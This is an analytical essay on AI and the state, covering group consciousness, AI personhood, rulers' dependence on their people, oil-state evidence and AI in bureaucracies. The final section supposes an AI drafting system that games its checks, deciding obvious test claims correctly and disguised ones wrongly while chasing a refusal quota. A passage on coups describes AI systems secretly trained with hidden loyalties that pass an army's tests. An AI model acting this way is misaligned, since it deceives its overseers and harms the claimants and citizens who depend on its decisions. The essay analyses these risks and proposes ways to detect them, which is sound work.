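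To find Φ, divide the system into two sets of parts, A and B. Hold A's present state fixed, set B's at random, and measure in bits how uncertain A's next state becomes. Averaged over A's possible states, this is EI(B→A), the effect of B on A. EI(A→B) is the same thing in the other direction. Now try every possible division and find the one with the lowest value of

(EI(A→B) + EI(B→A)) / min(|A|, |B|),

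where min(|A|, |B|) is the number of parts in the smaller set. Φ is the sum EI(A→B) + EI(B→A) for that division.

Suppose some clerks sit round a table, each holding a card that shows 0 or 1. If every clerk flips his own card once a minute, Φ is zero, because nobody's card depends on anybody else's. If each clerk instead copies the card of the person on his left, the best division cuts the table into two halves. Each half depends on the other through a single clerk, which makes one bit in each direction, so Φ is 2. Φ is still 2 with a thousand clerks, so adding members need not make a group more integrated.

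List gives three reasons why Φ is probably low for a state. A state's departments depend much more on their own staff than on each other. If half the cabinet started to act at random, the other half would still act fairly sensibly. Most of the thinking happens inside people's heads, not in the connections between them. He expects a state's Φ to be far below a mouse's. Tononi and his collaborators also hold that when one system contains another, only the level with the highest Φ is conscious, and for a state that would be the individual citizens. Schwitzgebel rejects this rule.

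Some evidence supports the theory. The cerebellum has more neurons than the cerebral cortex but doesn't seem to produce consciousness, and it appears to be much less integrated. When researchers stimulate the cortex with a magnetic pulse, a conscious person's brain responds in a complex way, and the response becomes simpler or more local as consciousness fades. But the computer scientist Scott Aaronson has described a system that does only mechanical calculation and would have a very high Φ. This example doesn't undermine List's argument, which only requires that a high Φ be necessary for consciousness.

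A bigger problem for him is that nobody can calculate Φ for a brain or a government, so the comparison with a mouse is an educated guess. He also admits that groups could be conscious on a rival view, global workspace theory, which ties consciousness to a central exchange that collects information and sends it round the whole system, something like what a well-run cabinet office does. He replies that the rival theory explains awareness and not experience, which is plausible, but the same doubt applies to most theories of consciousness. States are probably not conscious, but a stronger claim would be rash. The dispute affects AI too, since on Tononi's theory an AI's consciousness would depend on the physical wiring of its computers and not on how intelligent its answers are.

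### Persons who might feel nothing

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think people can decide what they would owe to AI systems without settling any of this. Most writers on the subject ask whether AI is sentient, meaning capable of experiences that feel good or bad. But sentience may not earn anybody much respect. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar note that hardly anyone denies that pigs are sentient, yet this does pigs little good.

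They start instead from the two capacities Rawls required of a full member of society, which he called the moral powers. Rawls wanted principles of justice that citizens could share despite deep disagreements about religion and philosophy, so his definition of a person could not depend on a disputed theory of the soul or the mind. The first capacity, a sense of justice, is the ability to understand and apply fair terms of cooperation and to act from them. The second, a conception of the good, is the ability to form, revise and rationally pursue a view of what is worthwhile in life. If a colleague shares the work fairly, has given up law for beekeeping, and is saving to buy a farm, people can see that she has both capacities without a theory of consciousness.

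A critic will say that a person's plans matter because she would be miserable if they failed. A system that could never feel good or bad might have goals without having a good of its own. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar deny that either power needs sentience, and add that treating a person only as something that can suffer would seriously wrong her. The critic can accept this last point, because sentience may be necessary for being a person even if it isn't enough.

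If they are right, philosophers have four options: add a sentience requirement to Rawls's definition, abandon the definition, give artificial persons exactly the same rights as humans, or accept them as persons and rethink what persons owe one another. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar tentatively choose the last. Artificial persons would differ from humans in what makes them the same individual over time, what keeps them in existence, and why they cooperate. For example, "one person, one vote" would be a poor rule if a voter could make a thousand copies of itself the night before an election. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar also doubt that today's designs could acquire the two powers by accident. Developers would have to aim for them and give a system lasting memory and stable commitments.

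On this view, BP might seem to be a person too, since a company with a working ethics committee and a mission that it revises every few years appears to have something like both powers. Rawls could reply that persons are "the basic units of thought, deliberation, and responsibility". A company relies on its employees, who are already persons, to think for it, whereas a single AI agent has no members to do so. An institution made up of many AI agents would be like the company, so its members might be persons without the institution being one.

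After the flood, the provinces will probably want to replace the river agents. On List's view, if the agents have no conscious experience, replacing them is a repair. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar's view implies that agents with both of Rawls's moral powers would be persons, so the provinces would have to justify replacing them as they would a punishment. This makes List's remedy riskier than it looks. He wants developers to build moral agency into high-stakes systems, and that agency is very close to a sense of justice, which is one of the two powers. A developer who built it to satisfy a regulator would be halfway to making an artificial person, and might do better to accept the liability.

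## What happens to a state that no longer needs its people?

When the three provinces let software open the gates of their dams, they stopped needing the engineers who had opened them. An engineer can refuse to flood a village, or strike until somebody repairs the oldest dam. A government that also replaced its tax inspectors, soldiers and clerks would leave hardly anyone who could refuse it anything. How much this should worry people depends on how much of governments' good behavior today comes from needing the people they govern.

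### Tilly's bargain

The American sociologist Charles Tilly gave the classic account of this dependence in *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990). European rulers spent most of their revenue on preparing for wars, fighting them or paying for past ones. They needed money, food, horses and men, most of which belonged to other people. Subjects hid their grain, ran away from recruiting officers and sometimes killed tax collectors. Rulers could use force, but they often found it cheaper to bargain. They confirmed towns' privileges, gave people courts to complain to, or let assemblies vote on taxes. Tilly treats many of the rights that people gained as a by-product of paying for armies.

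Charles I of England, for example, had ruled for eleven years without a parliament when he ran short of money to fight the Scots in 1640 and had to summon one. Within about a year he had agreed to a law requiring a parliament at least every three years and given up levies he had collected without consent. The civil war that alarmed Hobbes began in the summer of 1642.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) apply Tilly's argument to modern states. A government that needs skilled workers has a reason to build schools, and one that needs willing soldiers has a reason to give them political rights. They mention South Korea and Taiwan, where autocrats invested in education and the rule of law, and democracy followed after two generations. The link is loose, though, since China has also educated an enormous workforce without becoming a democracy.

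Even when a ruler depends on them, people can bargain only if enough of them can withhold what the ruler needs at the same time. Russian serfs supplied the tsars with grain, taxes and soldiers for centuries but got very little in return, because their landlords kept them in place and they could seldom act together.

In *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime* (1985), Tilly pointed out that many states that became independent in the twentieth century acquired their military organisation from abroad. Their armies could therefore grow strong without the concessions that European rulers had made to pay for theirs.

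### An illustration: the tax strike

Suppose a government raises 100 units of revenue a year. Taxes on wages, shops and small farms supply 80, which the government can collect only if millions of people cooperate. A state-owned copper mine supplies the other 20. The people want an elected assembly that controls the budget. The ruler estimates that granting one would cost him 30 units, mostly money he now spends on palaces and gifts for his relatives. If he refuses, he thinks there is an even chance that everyone will stop paying tax, which would cost him 80. Refusing would therefore cost him 40 on average, so he is better off granting the assembly.

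Suppose instead that the mine brings in 80 units and the people only 20. A tax strike would now cost the ruler 20, which is less than the assembly would cost him, so he refuses the assembly even if he is certain the people will strike. He does this without being any crueller than before, and although the people are just as brave and united.

Rich countries today are closer to the first case. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) reports that in 2022, taxes on companies supplied only 11.5% of the revenue of the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy states.

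The illustration leaves out the people who work for the ruler. In the second case, the miners could cut off 80 units by going on strike, so he has to treat a few hundred miners very well. He also needs police officers to break up protests, and some of them may have cousins among the protesters. AI could matter more than copper because it might replace both the miners and the police officers.

### Drift, incentives and coups

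Three works from 2025 argue that AI could free rulers from this dependence. Kulveit and colleagues think this could happen without anyone intending it. They distinguish people's explicit influence on a state, such as through elections, from the implicit influence they have because the state needs them to work, pay taxes, fight and run its offices. They suspect the implicit influence may matter more, although it is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a modern state without it.

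In their account, AI gradually does more of the work in the economy, so governments come to depend on taxes on AI profits. Automated police and soldiers can't refuse an order or side with a crowd. AI systems help draft and interpret laws, until ordinary people need AI to understand them. A government would have a sensible reason for each step. Its rivals may be automating, and machines are cheaper than clerks, don't take bribes and don't build up a personal following.

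Such a state might even be pleasant to live in. Kulveit and colleagues expect that crime and petty corruption could fall and public services could improve, while people lost the ability to change anything important. They call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, the state treats people as a nuisance to manage, and they struggle to keep basic freedoms.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the obvious remedy, taxing the AI companies and paying everyone an income, would shift economic leverage from the people to the government. People who live on state payments can't threaten a tax strike, and the government can threaten to stop the payments.

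Today's pensioners are a problem for this argument. They pay less tax than workers do and nobody expects them to fight, yet political parties court them because they vote. A defender of the argument could say that pensioners are safe because workers and soldiers maintain the political system in which pensioners vote, and a government that cancelled an election would face a general strike. This is plausible, but nobody can confirm it without seeing elections in a state that no longer depends on its workers.

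Drago and Laine's argument relies more on self-interest. In their view, states and large companies care about ordinary people because they bring in a return, usually through taxes or profits, and can affect who stays in power. Once AI supplies the revenue, governments lose their reason to pay for schools, roads and a safety net. Parents might still prefer a human teacher, but nobody with money would have an incentive to fund the school. A country that taxed its AI companies to pay everybody an income could fall behind one that didn't. Drago and Laine call this the intelligence curse, after the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in minerals to end up poorer and worse governed than others.

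They support this claim with examples of older technologies that changed how many people a ruler needed. Bronze was scarce, so only a small class of chariot-riding warriors had bronze weapons, and they dominated everyone else. Iron was plentiful enough to arm large infantries, and power spread more widely. The iron case is suggestive, but Rome's emperors also ruled through masses of infantry with iron swords, so a ruler who needs many soldiers may still not need to consult them.

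Drago and Laine also say the curse is taking hold when a government's sources of revenue look less like the OECD average and more like those of Norway, Saudi Arabia or the Democratic Republic of the Congo. By their figures, Norway gets about 30% of its state revenue from oil, and the Congo gets about a third from mining. Yet Norway has one of the highest standards of living in the world, while nearly three-quarters of Congolese live on less than $2.15 a day. The share alone is therefore a weak warning sign, since countries with almost the same share can differ this much.

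*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, is about people who want power and use AI to take it. Coups normally need many helpers. In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow planned to use elite troops against the Russian parliament building, where Boris Yeltsin was holding out. The troops would not storm it, and the coup collapsed within three days. The report describes several ways in which AI could remove this obstacle:

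- A head of state or a general openly replaces staff and soldiers with AI systems that obey only him.
- Somebody at an AI company secretly trains systems to be loyal to him. They pass the army's tests, and the army puts them into service.
- A small group has much better AI than anyone else for hacking, designing weapons and planning, and uses it to gain power until it can stage a coup.

Hacking, at least, is no longer hypothetical. Anthropic's Mythos Preview can already write working attacks, and a company that builds such a model has it before anyone else does. Breaking into computers is still far from controlling a country. Among other defences, the Forethought report recommends that companies check models for hidden loyalties and that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. A plotter then couldn't be sure that every supplier's AI would obey him.

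These arguments depend on different facts. Kulveit and colleagues' argument holds only if AI replaces people in most of the economy and the administration, and if competition punishes governments and firms that hold back. Drago and Laine's argument also requires governments to follow their new incentives, which Norway mostly hasn't done. A coup requires much less automation. A general could use machines to seize a country that still gets 80 of its 100 units of revenue from ordinary taxpayers. But a coup also requires someone who wants to seize power and can get past the people whose job is to stop him.

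The army and the police therefore matter more than the tax system. If the taxpayers strike and the soldiers are machines, the ruler can seize the money. He will probably collect less, because people hide their goods and the most skilled emigrate, but he doesn't have to give them an assembly. If the revenue comes from machines and the soldiers are human, the soldiers may still take the people's side. States that live on oil are roughly in this second situation, so they can test only the part of the argument about revenue.

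### What oil did to democracy

A rentier state is one that gets most of its income from natural resources or other outside sources. If Tilly was right, such a state should have less need to bargain with its people, who should find it harder to win democracy. The political scientist Michael Ross tested this in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) with data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997, and found that states that depended more on oil exports were less democratic. He found evidence for several causes, including large security forces, and low taxes and generous spending that reduced pressure for democracy.

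But comparing countries in this way can mislead, because Saudi Arabia and Denmark differ in many ways besides their oil. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, tried to solve this problem by comparing each country with itself over time, so that lasting differences such as religion or colonial history couldn't affect the result. Using data going back to 1800, they looked at 53 countries that relied on natural resources. Only eight seemed to become less democratic as their resource income rose, while 19 seemed to become more democratic and 26 showed no clear pattern. In a statistical test on 163 countries, higher oil income was associated with slightly more democracy.

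Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reran these tests with the same data and concluded that both sides were partly right. Haber and Menaldo could learn very little from most of the two centuries, because no country produced as much as $100 of oil per person per year (in 2007 dollars) until 1918, and only four did in 1949. By 2006, 49 countries did.

From 1940 to 1980, dictatorships with and without oil became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, dictatorships without significant oil became democracies more than twice as often as those with it. If only countries with at least $500 of oil per person count as producers, the ratio is about five to one.

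Andersen and Ross also criticised how Haber and Menaldo had used their 53 countries. Many of these became more democratic after the 1970s, and Haber and Menaldo concluded from this that oil had not harmed democracy. But most of the world became more democratic in that period, and countries without oil did so faster. This criticism seems right, because a dictatorship can become a little more open over thirty years and still be much less open than it would have been without oil.

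The size of the effect is less certain, because the result depends heavily on the year oil is assumed to have started to matter. Andersen and Ross estimated how a country's score on a 0-to-100 measure of democracy changes when its yearly oil income rises by $2,618 per person, a typical difference in their data. The score falls by about one point over five years if oil started to matter in 1980, and by 4.7 points if it started to matter in 1984.

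Oil also explains only about 3% of the variation in democracy scores within the oil countries after 1984, and perhaps 4.5% within the authoritarian ones. Andersen and Ross think their method understates the effect, because oil keeps dictatorships from becoming democratic but makes no difference, on average, to existing democracies.

Later work mostly supports them. Many countries, particularly secretive ones, don't publish complete figures. Lall, a political scientist, filled the gaps with statistical estimates and found that oil was associated with less democracy, but only after the nationalisations of the 1970s. He also confirmed the results of Kristopher Ramsay, who had studied oil's effect on democracy using natural disasters elsewhere in the world, which change the price of oil for reasons unrelated to a country's own politics. Ahmadov (2013), in *Oil, Democracy, and Context*, pooled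 earlier studies and found a negative link between oil and democracy overall, though it varied considerably between regions and kinds of institutions.

A country's institutions before the money arrives seem to matter most. In a 2019 article that Drago and Laine cite, Masi and Ricciuti found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those that were already fairly democratic did not. Norway had been a stable democracy for more than sixty years, with a competent and honest civil service, before it found oil.

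Autocracies with similar oil wealth can also treat their people very differently. Drago and Laine quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries earned slightly more than $8,000 of resource income per person between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same ruler since the 1970s. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell from 263 to 109, and most people stayed poor. Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to the threat of revolt, which led Oman's rulers to spend money on the population.

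Drago and Laine don't find this reassuring, because a ruler who buys off his people can change his mind later. They also expect AI to make it much easier for rulers to detect and defeat a revolt. This second objection is more serious, because if fear of an uprising saved the children of Oman, a ruler with reliable automated police would have little reason to spend the money.

The oil evidence is fairly encouraging for working democracies, since it suggests that a new source of revenue doesn't usually destroy them. People who live under a dictatorship have more reason to worry. But every oil state still needs people for its army and police, so the oil evidence can't show what happens when a ruler needs neither taxpayers nor soldiers. Oil also runs out, which is partly why Saudi Arabia has started to build up other industries. Drago and Laine expect no such pressure from AI because it doesn't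 run out, although data centres still need electricity and new chips.

### Who gets the money?

Andersen and Ross date the change to the 1970s because that is when governments began to receive most of the income from oil. Until the late 1960s, seven large Western companies controlled most of the trade and kept most of the profits. Governments then nationalised the oilfields or renegotiated their contracts, and nationalisations peaked between 1973 and 1976. One study they cite estimates that governments' share of the profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% in 1974. Andersen and Ross think this money helped autocrats survive the wave of democratisation in the 1980s and 1990s, but say they can't prove it.

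So the state gained freedom from its people only after it took the money from the companies. AI ownership today looks more like oil ownership in the 1950s, since private companies own most of the leading models. Drago and Laine assume governments will tax these companies heavily as they grow, but also expect the companies to become "the new rentiers", with economic power that only states used to have.

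Suppose four AI companies replace the copper mine in the invented country and each pays 20 units of tax. The whole population can still threaten to withhold 20 units by striking, but any one company can threaten to withhold the same amount by moving abroad, and its directors can decide to do so in an afternoon. Fred Block argued that ministers already have to worry about investors' confidence. In this country it would be almost their only concern, and the companies could probably decide whether the assembly was abolished or restored.

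In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) take the danger of a weak state as seriously as that of an overpowering one. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds humans at all decision-making tasks. They start from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's idea that free societies exist in a "narrow corridor" where the state and society are each strong enough to restrain the other. On one side of the corridor is the despotic Leviathan, a state that dominates its society. On the other is the absent Leviathan, a state too weak to keep order or protect anybody's rights.

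Bullock and colleagues think AGI could push a country out of the corridor in either direction. Better surveillance and more obedient government offices would strengthen the state. But if powerful AI spreads quickly to private groups, they may be able to do things that only governments could do before, and people may no longer see why they should obey the government. For example, a company might offer its customers security patrols and settle their disputes in minutes, while the public court takes two years. Its customers would have less and less reason to pay for the court, and people who couldn't afford the company would be left with an unfunded court.

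Bullock and colleagues also describe a case in which better AI changed very little. A government tested a system for detecting fraudulent firms, and inspectors' visits confirmed that it had correctly identified firms that existed only on paper. The tax department still acted late and inconsistently because it had no clear procedure for following up the warnings. A government can therefore learn far more about its population without gaining much control over it. This makes a sudden despotic Leviathan less likely, though a department could fix this problem by writing a procedure or letting the software close the firms itself.

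The two dangers can occur together, because a state can have power over its citizens but little over the companies that supply its revenue and police software. Ordinary people could then lose influence over both the government and the companies it has to please.

### A freer state, for whom?

If AI let a government depend less on its people, its despotic power would grow most directly, because the government could skip negotiations it now has to hold. Its infrastructural power would probably grow too, once officials had learned to act on what the AI systems found. The government would also become more autonomous from society in Skocpol's sense, at least from workers and taxpayers. Officials could impose the fifty-hectare cap on farms without the tenants' support, or reject it even though two million tenants wanted it.

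Relative autonomy could grow or shrink depending on who owned the AI. A state that owned it could fund itself and ignore nervous investors even in ordinary times. If a few companies owned it, the state would depend more on them than it does on investors now. Its legal sovereignty wouldn't change either way, but a government whose police relied on foreign models would be vulnerable to an embargo, much as Iran was in 1951. Bureaucratic autonomy would shrink, at least for human officials, because a ministry needs staff to develop its own ideas.

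The freedom a state gains by no longer needing its people would belong to whoever gave the orders. An army of machines that carried out a president's instructions perfectly would have great operational autonomy but no aims of its own, like Weber's regiment out of contact with headquarters. The country would have a dictator whose staff were machines. The direct result would be rule by very few humans, not the rule by AI that people often imagine.

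A state that no longer needs its people might also be less of a state than before. Soldiers swear loyalty to a crown or a constitution, so they can go on serving when the ruler dies. If a president has his machines trained to obey him personally, it is unclear whom they should obey after he dies, and his son, his security chief and the engineer with the passwords may each claim control. Skinner's state is distinct from its ruler, and its debts and army pass to the next government, but this president's army would be closer to his private property.

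A ruler who replaces his generals with AI because they might refuse an order also has to trust systems that he probably can't check himself. If the systems' training has gone wrong, or somebody has given them a secret loyalty, the people who could have stopped them no longer work for him.

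## Could AI come to run a state from the inside?

Ministers had to rely on staff they could not check long before software could replace them. In 1918 Weber called bureaucracy a "living machine", and he admired how well it ran. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (Schmitz and Bryson, 2025) quotes his view that a fully developed bureaucracy is to other organisations what mechanical production is to non-mechanical production.

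Weber also thought bureaucracy was hard to steer. A minister stays for a few years, while the officials have the files and decades of experience, and can keep what they know to themselves. Weber compared the minister to an amateur facing experts. Even an absolute monarch had this problem. Frederick the Great of Prussia issued decrees against serfdom, and in Weber's account his officials ignored them as the passing ideas of an amateur.

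Weber's remedy was a parliament that could question officials and demand their files. This can work because an official knows why she did something and wants to keep her job. An AI system in her post has no job to lose and may have even more expertise.

### How a task becomes a decision

Suppose a ministry decides 100,000 disability claims a year and buys an AI system to draft the decisions. Nobody ever proposes that the system should take over, and at first an official reads every draft and makes up her own mind.

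The first difficulty is that there are too many drafts for officials to check. At twenty minutes each, checking them all would take about 33,000 hours, or roughly twenty people working full time. The ministry bought the system to save those salaries, so officials soon read only a sample and the claims that people complain about.

Expertise then moves from officials to the system. The law may say that people qualify for a benefit if they can't "reasonably" work, and somebody has to decide what this means for a lorry driver with epilepsy. Caseworkers used to argue about such cases and send the hardest ones to their superiors. The system draws a line and applies it to every such driver, though no minister chose the line and nobody wrote it down. An official who suspects the line is wrong may find it hard to challenge, having seen far fewer claims than the system has processed.

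Officials also get used to accepting the drafts. They can blame the system if they accept a bad draft, but they have to explain themselves if they override it and turn out to be wrong. Habit alone may be enough to make them accept drafts. In a 1999 experiment, the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight. Students with a usually reliable computer aid missed more of the problems it failed to mention than students with only the gauges did. They also followed wrong advice that the gauges contradicted. Trained officials may do better than students, but they also have more files to get through.

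Finally, the people who could decide a claim from scratch retire or lose their jobs. The US General Services Administration, which manages federal buildings and purchasing, announced plans in April 2026 to automate a million hours of work a year, according to the Independent Media Institute's *Ready or Not, AI Government is Already Here*. It had already cut nearly 40% of its staff since October 2024.

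The minister can still lawfully switch the system off, but then 100,000 people will get no decision. Before the system, she didn't read the claims either, but she could call in somebody who had, ask why the lorry driver got nothing, and tell the office to do it differently. Losing the staff is the most serious of these changes, because a ministry that still has them can fix the others by spending more on checking.

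### An illustration: checking 2,000 files

Suppose the system departs from the ministry's policy in 1,000 of its 100,000 decisions, and the ministry checks a random 2% of the files. It should find about 20 of the departures, and it will not contact the people affected by the other 980 or so.

The check is still useful. It will usually find between 11 and 29 departures, so the ministry learns that the error rate is somewhere near 1%. If the checkers sort their results, they may also notice that most of the 20 were, say, seasonal workers, and can then pull out every seasonal worker's file. But a random sample is poor at finding departures that are rare:

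| Departures among 100,000 decisions | Expected number in the sample | Chance that the sample contains none |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 | practically zero |
| 100 | 2 | about 13% |
| 10 | 0.2 | about 82% |

Ten wrong decisions on defence contracts could matter a great deal to the state, though ten on disability claims would not. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one of the ten, the ministry would need to check about 26% of all files. These figures also assume that the checkers recognise every departure they see. If they accept half out of habit, they will find 10 of the 1,000.

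### What governments have done

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, gave the title of minister to Diella, an AI system that had begun that January as a chatbot on the government's website. It is the only AI system that a prime minister has called a minister. Diella was to assess every bid for public contracts, and Rama promised tenders "100% free of corruption", according to Akin Gump's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025).

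A year later Diella seemed to have decided very little. ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción, envuelta en un escándalo* (2026) describes an investigation by Balkan journalists who could not establish what part it played in tenders. The head of the procurement agency told them that the project was still in development and its technical specifications were barely finished. Diella has no ministry, staff or budget, and the government never named anyone to answer for Diella's decisions. Prosecutors accuse managers of the state agency that built and runs Diella of rigging tenders for bribes, though there is no sign that anyone used Diella to do it.

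Thirty-nine opposition deputies asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the parts of two presidential decrees that made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, Diella. The court refused on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons on 9 November. According to Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026), it held that the decrees gave duties only to Rama, so it could not review them as it would a general rule. It described Diella as an AI platform for processing procurement data that is not a member of the cabinet, has no legal personality and cannot act independently. The judges added that technology cannot create or transfer public powers, and that responsibility always stays with the official or body to whom the law gives the power. *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren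 virtuale* (2026) reports that two judges dissented and would have struck the provisions down.

So in law Albania has no AI minister. But Rama said in September 2026 that the government had started trying out AI modules in its legal departments and planned to extend them to all levels of the administration, according to *Албания подготвя национална програма за изкуствен интелект* (2026). If lawyers accept a module's drafts by habit, it could gain more influence than Diella has had so far.

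The United States has published much more about its systems, all of which are legally tools of the agencies that use them. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reports that the inventory of 14 April 2026 lists 3,611 uses of AI at 56 agencies, up from 1,757 a year earlier. Agencies had deployed or were piloting 1,818 of them. They classed 445 as high-impact, meaning the system can shape a decision with legal or other serious consequences for somebody. The Washington Examiner's *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable* counts 215 of these at the Department of Veterans Affairs and 114 at the Justice Department.

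The doubling partly reflects how uses are counted and reported. ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption* (2026) gives about 2,133 uses for the previous year, which would make the rise 69%. When FedScoop asked whether agencies were using more AI or just reporting it better, Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution said, "It's probably both and also NASA." Under the White House budget office's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies do not even have to certify that they use common commercial AI products.

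A bigger limitation is that the inventory counts every use equally, whether the tool summarises meetings or ranks a million claims. The inventory would show more about who governs if agencies also published how often officials overrule each high-impact system. The administration gave agencies until April 2026 to bring these systems up to minimum risk-management standards, but FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement, FBI Doubles AI Applications* found that parts of the Justice Department had not finished the assessments.

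The United Arab Emirates has announced the most ambitious plan. On 23 April 2026 its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, said that AI agents would handle half of the federal government's sectors, services and operations within two years. "AI is no longer a tool," he wrote in a post quoted in The National's *Half of UAE government services to be powered by AI* (2026). "It analyses, decides, executes and improves in real time." WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026) sets out the strategy that the Cabinet approved in November. The government will train 80,000 employees, run the agents on a single national platform, and aim to halve the time it takes to carry out operations and develop strategies.

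The UAE's plan to use agentic AI in half of its government operations is Cabinet policy, and its deadline has not yet arrived. Officials have also described the plan more modestly, with the slogan "Human leads, AI enables" (*UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations*, 2026). In Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations*, an Emirati finance company's technology chief says that 50% is achievable if services that AI only assists are counted, but that doubts about trust and accountability still hold back fully autonomous decisions in complex areas.

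The target mostly covers work that Weber would have given to officials. The Cabinet has also launched a "Cabinet AI Advisor" to help with its own decisions, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting*. An adviser needn't decide anything, but it works beside the people who are supposed to take responsibility, and they have no superiors who would notice if they came to rely on it.

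### Robodebt

From 2015, Australia's welfare agency used software to look for people who had under-reported their earnings while on benefits. The scheme, known as Robodebt, needed no AI in the modern sense. Benefits depended on earnings in each fortnight, but the tax office's records gave income for the whole year. When the software had no better data, it divided the year's income by 26 and assumed that the person had earned that amount every fortnight.

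Suppose a woman earned 2,000 dollars a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half, truthfully reporting that she was earning nothing. The software averaged her income over the year to 1,000 dollars a fortnight and applied that figure to every fortnight, including those on benefits. The agency then told her to repay money she had been entitled to. To avoid repaying it, she had to find payslips that might be several years old.

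Staff had used averaging before, but normally only after someone had looked into the case. The new scheme removed most of that work, and reviews rose from about 20,000 a year to about 20,000 a week. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that the method did not fit the law, but the royal commission into the scheme found that officials and ministers went ahead anyway. Ministers kept control of the software, wanted the savings and defended it in public. But the law no longer constrained the ministry, and the staff who might have noticed the problem no longer saw the individual cases.

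People outside the agency corrected it. Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled repeatedly in 2017 that averaging could not prove a debt. The government didn't appeal, but it kept averaging. In November 2019 it conceded in the Federal Court that the debt of one claimant, Deanna Amato, was unlawful, and it stopped relying on averages alone. In 2020 it promised to refund about 720 million Australian dollars. The royal commission reported in 2023.

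That took more than four years, even though the mistake could be explained in a sentence. Because the software treated everyone the same way, a concession in one woman's case undermined hundreds of thousands of debts. A court would have a harder time with a language model that weighed forty facts about each claimant and weighed them differently on different days. According to the Independent Media Institute, the Dutch tax authority wrongly penalised thousands of families using a self-learning system, and it is already harder to say what rule that system followed.

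### Obedient officials

Schmitz and Bryson deny that automation has to end this way. They argue that "ethics sinks", arrangements in which responsibility disappears between people and machines, result from how people design the software and the office around it. Weber's bureaucracy wrote everything down and fixed who answered to whom, which let outsiders see what it was doing, and AI could continue this work. Schmitz and Bryson would let a bureaucracy use AI if humans remain clearly accountable, the people who work with a system can verify that it works correctly, and it doesn't damage the administration's legitimacy or its long-term care for the state.

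A minister could gain a lot from an apparatus like this. She could change a rule in the morning and have every office apply it by lunchtime. She could run last year's claims through a proposed rule and see who would be worse off. An asylum seeker's chances would depend less on which official opened the file. Frederick's officials ignored his decrees on serfdom because they thought him an amateur, and an AI system would not have ignored them for that reason.

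But somebody has to run the system. In Albania, the agency accused of rigging tenders also operated the software that was supposed to clean them up. Even if Diella worked as intended, it would shift power from corrupt procurement officials to a small number of engineers and the companies whose technology it uses. Schmitz and Bryson themselves warn that a government that depends on a single supplier risks blackmail, and that the supplier could go bankrupt. A minister who wants to control her officials through software therefore needs an independent way to check the people who maintain it.

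The opposite view is that officials should not be perfectly obedient. *Artificial Intelligence, Bureaucratic Discretion, and Democratic Administration* argues that citizens are entitled to an official who gives reasons and considers their particular case. Algorithms rely on statistical patterns, so they handle unusual cases badly, and they also make it harder to see who is responsible. The article argues that AI may support officials, but humans should control decisions that affect rights.

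Half of this objection is probably fixable. Human officials also send out form letters. A ministry could require a system to cite the rule and the evidence in every refusal, and have an official hear appeals and reverse decisions. The stated reason might still have nothing to do with the result, but an official who reviews the file afresh can correct the result without knowing how the software reached it.

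Officials' ability to refuse orders is harder to replace. Schmitz and Bryson draw on the political theorist Bernardo Zacka, who argues that an administration stays steady partly because its officials have different moral outlooks. One may be strict, another kind, and a third willing to call a journalist. Replacing them all with the same AI system would remove that variety and could leave a state less able to resist extreme policies, even from a government that came to power lawfully.

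If software had replaced Frederick's officials, the serfs might have been freed sooner. But if a new government wanted to strip a minority of its pensions, the same software would do it within hours. Developers could train a system to refuse plainly illegal orders, but whoever chose which orders it refused would hold a veto over the government. It seems safer to keep enough human officials in the posts where refusal matters most, and accept that they will sometimes obstruct good policies too.

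### Would the apparatus want anything?

A minister can lose control of an apparatus that has no aims of its own, just as a driver can lose control of a car with faulty brakes. Suppose a system departs from the minister's policy on 1,000 disability claims, and all 1,000 departures are refusals. A system that misreads one kind of medical report would produce this pattern, and so would one that was trying to keep spending down.

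The ministry could tell them apart by instructing the system to stop refusing claims over late paperwork. If the system had simply misread the rules on late paperwork, refusals should fall. If they stay at the old level because the system now finds the medical evidence too thin, it seems to be aiming for a certain number of refusals on whatever grounds remain. The ministry could also send it invented claims, some obviously tests and others indistinguishable from real claims. A system that decides the obvious tests correctly and the disguised ones wrongly is behaving as if the checkers were an obstacle.

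Even then, the aim might be somebody else's. The ministry may have trained the system on decisions from years when caseworkers were under orders to save money. The supplier may earn a fee for every claim closed, or someone plotting a coup may have planted a secret loyalty in the system. Investigators would need to look for a person who gains from the refusals before concluding that the aim belonged to the system.

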